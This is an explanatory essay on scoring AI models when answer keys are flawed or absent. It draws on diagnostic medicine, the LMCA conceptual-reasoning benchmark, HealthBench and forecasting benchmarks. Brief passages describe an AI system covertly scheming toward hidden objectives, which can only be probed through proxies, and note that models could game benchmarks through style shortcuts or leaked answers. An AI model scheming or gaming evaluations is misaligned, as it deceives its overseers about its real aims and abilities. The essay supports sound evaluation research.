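# Ground truth for evaluating AI models on questions without verifiable answers

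## What a reference standard is, and what happens when it is wrong

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can find it. Most evaluations of AI models use questions whose answers are known or can be checked, such as solved mathematics problems or programming tasks with tests. The evaluator compares the model's answers with an answer key and reports the share that match. But people also ask AI models whether a philosophical argument holds, whether a policy would work, or whether another AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. Nobody has an answer key for these questions. An evaluator who still wants a score has to use a substitute for the key, often expert judgment, and the score is only as informative as that substitute. Medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests, and much of the useful vocabulary and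 arithmetic comes from there.

Experiment and proof can't currently settle whether some arguments are sound. For example, a researcher might propose to align future AI systems by having today's systems do the research, and a critic might object that nobody could tell the good research from the bad. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA, a benchmark made up of questions like this. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 texts on decision theory, philosophy, risks from advanced AI and other topics. Human researchers rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and the model under evaluation rates the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the human ones, times 100.

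A score of 100 would mean that the model had reproduced the human ratings exactly. But human ratings are noisy, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score roughly 85. A model that scored 95 would have to be reproducing the raters' errors too. The estimate is based on how closely the raters agree with one another, so it accounts for noise but not for a mistake they all make. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so anything Cooper consistently missed could skew the scores without being noticed.

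### Late answers, uncheckable answers and disputed questions

Some questions have answers that arrive late or are too hard to get. Nobody can grade a forecast about next year until next year, for example. In dentistry, inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root is visible in tissue under a microscope, but *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports that no estimate of how well ordinary X-rays detect it in living patients is based on that check, and that the human evidence comes from cadavers.

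Other questions have an answer that nobody can check, even with time and money. For example, an advanced AI system presumably either is or isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers cannot measure this directly because they cannot safely put the system where it could do serious harm and watch. They have to measure proxies, such as its behavior in honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal about whether it is scheming.

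With questions of value, people dispute whether there is a fact to find. A similar dispute arises in decision theory, the subject of another benchmark from Cooper and colleagues. The benchmark has 407 multiple-choice questions that test ability, and they expect a model that answers all of them correctly to score 100 or very nearly. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, and they leave these out of their index. An evaluator can report how often a model shares the attitudes of some group of people, or whether its attitudes cohere. But calling either figure "accuracy" assumes that one attitude is right, which is the point in dispute.

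Tasks also differ in how clearly anyone can define success. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing an idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

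Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Problems arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves traveled through. An evaluator in 1880 who used a panel of leading physicists as the answer key on that subject would have found high agreement among them, but the key would have been wrong. Adding more physicists would not have fixed it, because adding judges reduces the effect of random errors but not of errors the judges share.

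Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, which includes much of the work on making AI models more capable, the main question is whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, people ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well run and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics. When people must judge conceptual research, they have neither a clear metric nor these corrections, so they think about it, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, but he also includes part of alignment research, such as writing overall safety arguments.

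Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith excludes it because it made predictions that others could test. Work can also leave the category. Researchers can now run experiments on some hypotheses about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and cites the persistent disagreement in these fields. He also grants that philosophers often agree about which work is good while disagreeing about which conclusion is true. An evaluator could therefore assess either the quality of arguments or the truth of conclusions. LMCA aims at the quality of arguments, where agreement is easier to get, and a high score on it need not mean that a model reaches true conclusions.

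### Terms from diagnostic medicine

Evaluating a new diagnostic test raises the same problem in a simpler form, because the patient either has the disease or does not. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the disease is present. In its terms, a gold standard would be an error-free reference standard. When an AI model is evaluated, the model is the index test and the answer key, whatever its source, is the reference standard.

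According to Alkhattab and Bokhary, the 2024 version of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because a label that someone assigned may be uncertain.

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Suppose a model has to pick out the 50 unsound arguments in a set of 200. Prevalence is then 25%. If the model flags 45 of the 50 unsound arguments, its sensitivity is 90%. If it passes 120 of the 150 sound ones, its specificity is 80%.

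Two tests are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the other errs. Suppose two graders each wrongly reject 10% of sound arguments. If their errors are independent, both will reject about 1% of sound arguments. If both dislike the same unfamiliar style of argument, the figure could be as high as 10%. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers independence a reasonable assumption when, for example, the reference and the new test work by different mechanisms. A blood test and a scan meet that condition more easily than two readers of the same text.

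### The arithmetic of a faulty reference

Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, give a hypothetical case that shows how much damage an imperfect reference can do. There are 1,000 infected people and 1,000 healthy ones. The reference has a specificity of 100%, so it never marks a healthy person as infected, but its sensitivity is 60%, so it misses 400 of the infected. (The 60% is realistic: it is close to what they went on to estimate for bacterial culture, the standard method for melioidosis.) A new test has a true sensitivity and a true specificity of 95%. A study that trusts the reference would produce this table:

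| | Reference positive (600) | Reference negative (1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 570 | 430 (380 infected, 50 healthy) |
| New test negative | 30 | 970 (20 infected, 950 healthy) |

The new test's apparent sensitivity is 570 out of 600, or 95%, which is correct. Its apparent specificity is 970 out of 1,400, or 69%. Of the 430 results that would be counted as false positives, 380 are infections that the new test detected and the reference missed. Estimated prevalence would be 30%, when the true figure is 50%. The new test is right for 95% of the 2,000 people and the reference for 80%, but the two agree on only 77%, so someone who treated the reference as the truth would conclude that the more accurate test was mediocre.

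Sherwin derives the general formulas. Write *p* for prevalence, SeR and SpR for the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and SeT and SpT for those of the new test. If the two are conditionally independent, then:

```
apparent sensitivity =

  p × SeR × SeT + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) × (1 − SpT)
  -----------------------------------------------
          p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)


apparent specificity =

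  p × (1 − SeR) × (1 − SeT) + (1 − p) × SpR × SpT
  -----------------------------------------------
          p × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpR
```

The denominator of the sensitivity formula is the share of all cases that the reference marks positive, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share that both tests mark positive, either because both are right about a positive case or because both are wrong about a negative one. The melioidosis reference has no false positives, so the terms with (1 − SpR) are zero and the apparent sensitivity equals the true one. The infections it misses lower only the apparent specificity.

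Both formulas include prevalence, although sensitivity and specificity are not supposed to depend on it. If the two melioidosis tests stayed the same and only the share of infected people changed, the new test would appear 91% specific at a prevalence of 10% and 40% specific at 80%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) makes the same point about machine learning classifiers, with simulations that include a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity and a reference with 90% for both. If one case in ten is positive, the formula gives the classifier an apparent sensitivity of 50%, because negatives so outnumber positives that half of the cases the reference marks positive are really negative.

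These distortions make the new test look worse than it is, which is usual when errors are independent, but shared errors can make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) includes a constructed example with a prevalence of 20%, a reference that catches half of the true cases and gives no false positives, and a new test that catches 80%. With independent errors, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, although the new test has not improved. It now tends to miss the same patients as the reference, and the study never counts those patients as cases. Foody evaluated a classifier that was no better than chance, using a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases and whose errors were correlated with the classifier's. The classifier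 could still get a relatively high Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular summary of classification quality.

### Scoring a model against a flawed answer key

Suppose an answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions is right on 90 of them. A perfect model scores 90%, because the evaluator marks it wrong wherever the key is wrong. A model that copies the key scores 100%, though it is right on only 90 questions. A third model that repeats the key's ten errors and makes five more is right on 85 questions but scores 95%, so it ranks above the perfect model.

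If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the key's, it should score about 82%, because both are right on 81 questions and both are wrong, and so agree, on one. Without assuming independence, a reported score of 90% against this key could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on where the model's errors fall. Knowing how often the key is wrong is therefore not enough to correct the score.

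In dental AI, some models seem to share the errors of their reference standard. In 34 of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the model received, or its source was impossible to establish. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, both the reader and the model miss it, and the result counts as agreement. One commercial family of products had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% against specialists reading three-dimensional scans without knowledge of the other results. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients (the first covered only 60 teeth), so the choice of reference can't explain the whole gap. Still, sensitivity was lower against the three-dimensional scans, as we would expect if the products shared the X-ray readers' errors.

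Answer keys can be wrong even for questions that people can check. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished talking, and estimates from a sample of 197 clips that its labels are 97.1% accurate. The paper warns that accuracy much above that figure "would mean agreeing with labeller error". Its best model scores 86.13%, which is still below that limit. Three of the 197 human judgments behind the estimate were also wrong.

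Wrong labels can considerably lower the measured accuracy of strong models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that the best model's accuracy on a vision benchmark rises from 42.5% to 53.0% when the scoring accepts either the original or the corrected label. This change can only raise a score, but for the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of the errors under the original labels were on images that two judges both called mislabeled. Label errors can accumulate in hard benchmarks because a builder who selects items that good models fail will also select items where the models were right and the label was wrong.

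Some of these problems can be fixed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of physics benchmarks that sorts each apparent mistake into model error, grader error (the grading program failed to recognize a correct answer) or benchmark error (the problem or its official solution is defective). Only model errors count against the model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to flaws in how a benchmark was built and to mistakes inherited from older benchmarks. It also finds items with no stable single best answer, which correcting the answer key cannot fix.

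An auditor can rework the physics problem to see who was right, but nobody can do that for the objection to the alignment plan, so an evaluator there cannot directly check how often the reference is wrong. Evaluators have four main substitutes for a verifiable answer. With expert consensus, they treat the verdict that several qualified people reach by vote, averaging or discussion as correct. With resolved predictions, they ask for forecasts and later score the stated probabilities against what happened. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and the evaluator treats the winning answer, or the claim that survives criticism, as correct. With downstream consequences, someone acts on the model's answer and the evaluator looks at how things turn out.

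## Expert consensus as the reference

For decades, medical researchers have relied on expert consensus for conditions that no single test can diagnose, such as dementia and heart failure. They give each patient's records to a group of experts and use the group's diagnosis as the reference standard. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used this method, which they call panel diagnosis, and found that the panels had little in common.

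### How a panel reaches a verdict

Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues think these numbers are low, because researchers turn to panels when a diagnosis is difficult, and extra members make a wrong decision less likely. About six in ten panels included experts from more than one specialty.

The experts usually worked from written summaries. They saw raw material, such as the original scans, in only nine studies, so most panels had little chance of catching a misread scan. In 21 studies the panel also learned how patients fared later. This can make a diagnosis more credible, but follow-up is often missing for some patients, and usually not at random.

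Panel members can judge alone and have the researchers combine their verdicts, or they can decide together in a meeting. Meetings were three times as common. In a meeting, one member can point out a detail that the others missed, but a confident member can also win over colleagues who were right. Bertens and colleagues could not say which method is more accurate. In some studies, each expert first gave a diagnosis alone, and the whole panel discussed only the difficult patients. This saves time, but if all the experts make the same mistake about a patient, the panel won't discuss that patient.

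A panel also needs a rule for disagreements that remain. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified 73 skin growths as cancers or warts and split evenly on five of them. On four others, most of the specialists chose wart although the original label was cancer. Of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, only 29 reported how they handled disagreement. They voted, called in another expert or asked for more information, and one counted the disease as absent. Altogether, 67 studies (83%) left out information needed to repeat the procedure, and reporting did not improve over the years. Many papers mentioned only a "consensus diagnosis", without saying whether the experts voted or talked. Only 17 gave a figure for how reproducible the diagnoses were, which readers need to estimate how noisy the reference is.

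### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when panel members see the result of the test that their verdict is supposed to check. If the result influences their verdict, the researchers are partly checking the test against itself. Suppose a model agrees with a panel on 80 of 100 cases when the panel hasn't seen its answers. If the panel sees the answers and defers to the model on 10 of the other 20, agreement rises to 90%, although the model is no better. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) therefore says that researchers must hide the test's result from the panel.

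Hiding the new test's result from the experts may deprive them of information they need and lead them to misdiagnose more patients. Of the 53 studies in the review that reported what the panel could see, 32 withheld at least one result and 21 showed the panel everything. In two studies, the panel made a diagnosis without the new test's result, then saw the result and made another, a procedure Bertens and colleagues call staged unblinding. Comparing the two diagnoses shows how much the result changed the panel's judgment, but not whether it made the diagnosis more accurate.

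### Why LMCA grades arguments

LMCA applies expert judgment to philosophy and AI risk, where no later test or observation can verify an answer. It counts for 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and the AI company Anthropic released in August 2026. Two smaller benchmarks, DTBench and ACCoRD, count for 20% each. DTBench covers decision theory, and ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

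The raters judge arguments rather than the truth of philosophical positions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that people can judge an argument more easily and less subjectively than a conclusion, especially when they can see what the argument is responding to. Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Few people would claim to know whether it is true. But suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is reasonable unless Alice said she was discussing only finite cases, which would make it nearly irrelevant. People who disagree about utilitarianism could agree on this. Cooper and colleagues concede that they can't give much theoretical justification for the claim that arguments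 are easier to judge. As evidence, they offer an observation similar to Carlsmith's about philosophers, that people on both sides of an unsettled debate often recognize the same arguments as important. They add that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Raters give each objection seven scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score depends mainly on two of them, centrality and strength. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much a reader who had accepted the position should lower their confidence in it, so a product of 0.25 means that the objection refutes a quarter of the position. Raters start from this product and adjust the overall score for insight, clarity, errors and padding. An objection that only appeals to authority, such as by reporting that most philosophers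 reject a view, gets zero for strength. Raters therefore have to assess reasons, even though the evaluator then accepts their verdict on authority.

One position in the dataset is a joke argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too. The raters scored that objection between 0.95 and 1. In this case, readers can see from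 the reasoning alone that the experts are right and the model is wrong.

### How closely LMCA's raters agree

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections in LMCA. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in all, only 679 more than the number of objections, so more than half of the objections have just one rating, and their "average" human rating is a single person's rating. Other teams rely on that person's judgment when they reuse the data. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, scores models on 747 LMCA objections against a single reference rater.

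To find out how much ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 objections and two more rate some of them. The raters worked without seeing one another's ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, not merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement with a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores, where 0 is perfect agreement. The raters' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final group average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, was 0.169 away. The comparison favors the humans a little, because each person's final ratings were part of the average.

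Ratings from outside this exercise show the same pattern. On 209 objections that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text, and discussion usually resolved them. Three remained large after discussion. One was about an objection in the debate over whether a lack of money makes people less free. The objection compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and claims it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave it overall scores of 0.70 to 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. If Cooper had been the only rater, as with much of LMCA, the answer key would have contained the minority view,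 and a model that agreed with the other three would have lost points.

LMCA is also somewhat exposed to incorporation bias, because Cooper, the reference rater, saw results from the kind of system that the benchmark evaluates. She rechecked the ratings where the strongest language models disagreed with hers most, and had model judgments available when she double-checked the 52 test objections. The team had the impression that the second look helped much more than the models' judgments did. They also keep the original ratings, so others could score a model against both versions, as in staged unblinding.

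A simple statistical model shows what LMCA's estimated ceiling of 85 implies. If each rating is the objection's true quality plus random error, the best achievable correlation is:

```
ceiling = √( variance of true quality / variance of ratings )
```

A ceiling of 0.85 then implies that true quality accounts for about 72% of the variance in the ratings, since 0.85² ≈ 0.72. But this calculation counts everything the raters have in common as true quality. Suppose 12 of those 72 percentage points come from a shared bias. Ratings that matched true quality perfectly would then score only about 0.77, since √0.60 ≈ 0.77, while a model that had also learned the raters' bias could still reach 0.85.

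Scoring by correlation ignores whether a model is harsh or generous overall and rewards it for telling better objections from worse ones. With squared error, a weak model can do well by giving everything a middling score. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models did better than they would have by giving every objection the dataset's average. But no scoring formula removes shortcuts in the data. The team's own long objections are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by recognizing the style.

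As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start bunching near their ceiling around August 2027. DTBench is already close to that point. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of its questions right, so the benchmark can hardly separate the best models any more. The questions test reasoning about cases where, for example, someone can reliably predict the model's choice or the model is dealing with copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all.

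### HealthBench and disagreement among physicians

LMCA depends on a few people partly because few people work on its subjects, whereas medicine has many experts to draw on. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries for HealthBench, which it released in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote criteria for judging responses to 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a response meets each criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

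The physicians who graded responses for OpenAI's HealthBench did not agree very well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites agreement rates of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's own analysis, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The paper also analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases. On kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians' result works out at roughly 0.36.

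Although the pool of physicians was large, exactly two graded the response in 94% of cases, so most disagreements were ties. Larger panels expose more disagreement. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious skin lesions, and all eight agreed on only 424 of them.

Differences in leniency explain little of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench. Only 2.4% of the variation in judgments came from which physician was grading and 15.8% from which criterion applied. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Physicians split more often when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording (28.0% of cases) than when there was no such uncertainty (13.2%). When the medical question itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, so agreement was a poor guide to whether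 the question had a settled answer. This may be because physicians can agree that a response acknowledges uncertainty properly without knowing the answer themselves.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the same person judges the same case differently on different occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 81.8% comes from this inconsistency. Adding graders would average the inconsistency out.

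### Labels that keep the disagreement

Evaluators usually reduce the experts' opinions to one label before scoring a model. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make a model look better than it is. The paper studies skin conditions, for which a dermatologist looking at a photograph often gives a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions. In a typical arrangement, described in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, three dermatologists each list possible diagnoses and rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Each list reflects one expert's uncertainty, and differences between the lists add more.

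Suppose two of three dermatologists favor eczema in each of 100 cases, and the third favors psoriasis. A majority vote labels all 100 cases eczema, so a model that always answers "eczema" scores 100%. If the votes reflect the real odds, the model is right in about 67 cases.

Three opinions are too few to estimate those odds precisely, so Stutz and colleagues use the experts' answers to estimate which sets of probabilities are plausible for each case, rather than simply using vote shares. They draw many such sets at random, score the model against each, and average the results. The spread between draws shows how uncertain the score is. They found significant uncertainty about the right answer in a large portion of their dataset, and they report that standard evaluation severely overestimated performance and that results could change by several percentage points.

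*The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on endometriosis, suggests labels that also record conflicts between scans, surgery and tissue samples. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates how strict and how reliable each annotator is instead of counting all votes equally. These methods make scores reflect disagreement more accurately, but they don't help when the experts agree on a wrong answer. If three dermatologists all mistake psoriasis for eczema, a label based on their opinions will show eczema with high confidence.

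### Experts who share a school of thought

People who learned from the same teachers and books may agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, nail specialists agreed closely among themselves (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and AI systems agreed fairly well with each other (0.66). But agreement between dermatologists and AI systems was below zero, though the margin of error was wide. A panel drawn from the specialists or from the AI systems would have looked reliable, but its internal agreement would not have indicated which group to believe.

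Experts and models can also struggle with the same cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to classify skin lesions and collected 190 images that the networks consistently got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed these images along with 80 that the networks had got right. Agreement between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the images the networks had got right and 0.08 on those they had got wrong. Agreement among the dermatologists fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. Poor image quality explains part of the result, and some of the labels may be wrong. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that experts' and models' errors are independent.

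LMCA is open to this criticism because its raters come from a small circle. Four of the six people who rated the test objections are also LMCA authors. The best reply is that the raters often disagree about philosophy. On one objection, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion still largely agreed on how strong it was, which is hard to explain if they were only applying a shared doctrine. They could still share a taste in arguments, though, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. A better test would be to have philosophers from another tradition rate the same objections without seeing the existing scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, does something similar with two independent groups of physicians. Both groups graded the same 5,750 responses, and the paper reports substantial but uneven agreement between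 them.

### Models that are better than the panel

When expert consensus is the reference, as with any flawed answer key, a model loses points wherever it is right and the panel is wrong. Agreement with the panel therefore can't show that a model has become better than the experts.

Defenders can reply that experts often recognize better answers than they would have written themselves. On HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinical work, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. So standards that physicians helped to set can rank a model above physicians. This works because a single doctor writing a single answer will forget things that the profession knows. But a model would lose points for a discovery that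 contradicted what the profession believes. In medicine, patient outcomes could eventually settle such a dispute, but philosophical arguments have no comparable outcomes to check.

Reading the model's reasoning could also change an expert's mind, just as LMCA's raters changed theirs when colleagues pointed out something they had missed. But then the expert's rating is no longer independent of the model being evaluated. Evaluators need to show experts the reasoning to credit the model for insights the panel lacks, but doing so risks rewarding the model for being persuasive. Recording the experts' ratings before and after they read the reasoning would at least show how much of the model's score depends on persuasion.

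LMCA's defenders can also answer that a flawed reference is still good enough to detect large errors. The best models remain well below the estimated ceiling, and some of their mistakes, like the one about Aunt Dahlia, are plain once someone explains them. The reference will be less useful once the remaining disagreements are mostly close calls, which by the team's forecast could be as soon as 2027.

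### Questions of value

On some questions, expert agreement determines the correct answer. If competent speakers all use a word in a certain way, that is what the word means. Physicians' agreement also partly determines whether a treatment meets the accepted standard of care, because physicians set that standard. But they can agree that the standard is good for patients and be wrong.

Benchmarks often mix questions where expert agreement is evidence about the answer with questions where it determines the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, though the models agreed only moderately. OpenAI, which created HealthBench, lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagreed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026)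 goes further and calls expert labels a "contingent social artifact" even for a task like classifying bone marrow cells. That seems right about the labels, but a cell presumably has a type whatever pathologists call it, so their agreement is only evidence of that type.

Under LMCA's rubric, raters judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. A survey could check the guess, but there is no outside check on the rater's own reaction. Cooper and colleagues found that clashes of intuition caused far less disagreement than differences of interpretation, so the missing check may affect few scores. It matters more for someone who wants to use expert panels on ethics directly. Keeping the spread of opinion, as Stutz and colleagues do, would not solve the problem. A 70–30 split among experts on a skin lesion can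 serve as a rough estimate of how likely each diagnosis is, but on a moral question it may show only how opinion divides, and nobody has shown that a model siding with the 30% is mistaken.

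## Resolved predictions as the reference

If every member of a panel makes the same mistake, an evaluator can't detect it from the panel's own records. But an evaluator can check a forecast against what later happened, whatever the experts believed. This requires a question with a deadline and a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what evidence will count as a yes. "Will measles get worse in America?" lacks both, so an evaluator could instead ask, "Will the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025?" The model states a probability, and the evaluator scores it once the outcome is known.

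### The Brier score

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

```
Brier score = (f − o)²
```

A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

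Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *f*, the score they should expect is:

```
p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²  =  (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)
```

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Some rules that look just as sensible aren't strictly proper. If the evaluator used the plain gap instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so could expect a better score by exaggerating.

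A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster will often give a high probability to something that doesn't happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideal label for a forecast would be a probability, but the evaluator sees only one outcome. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically shifts the difference on any one question by about nine times that much. An evaluator would need more than 300 independent questions to be reasonably confident which forecaster was better.

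Real questions are rarely independent. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. If the strain spread, many of the answers would be yes, so the 15 questions carried less information than 15 unrelated ones. Metaculus now gives related questions less weight. In its 2024 tournament for AI forecasting bots, one bot ranked 40th among the bots partway through, but first when Metaculus compared each bot with professional forecasters on the questions both had answered. Metaculus attributed such differences to noise.

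### ForecastBench and the best human forecasters

Evaluators can save time by asking models about events that have already happened, but then the answer may leak. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, warn that estimates of when a model's knowledge ends can be wrong, and that later rounds of training may add newer facts. A model that searches the web may also find a page written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting competitions. The system's developers estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of its search results. The system led by only 0.003, so leaks that gave away the answers to 3% of the questions could account for the whole lead.

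ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. In the original design, its operators released 1,000 questions every two weeks from nine sources. Some came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of real events. A program generated the rest, such as whether protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%, from regularly updated datasets. For each dataset question, models gave forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 were pairs of questions, and models had to give the probability of each combination of answers.

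Market questions can stay open for years, so ForecastBench scores them provisionally against the latest crowd forecast. If the crowd's forecast is 70% and a model's is 90%, the model gets a penalty of 0.04 until the question resolves, even if its forecast is better. A model that matches the crowd gets no penalty, so copying the crowd is the best strategy while a question is open.

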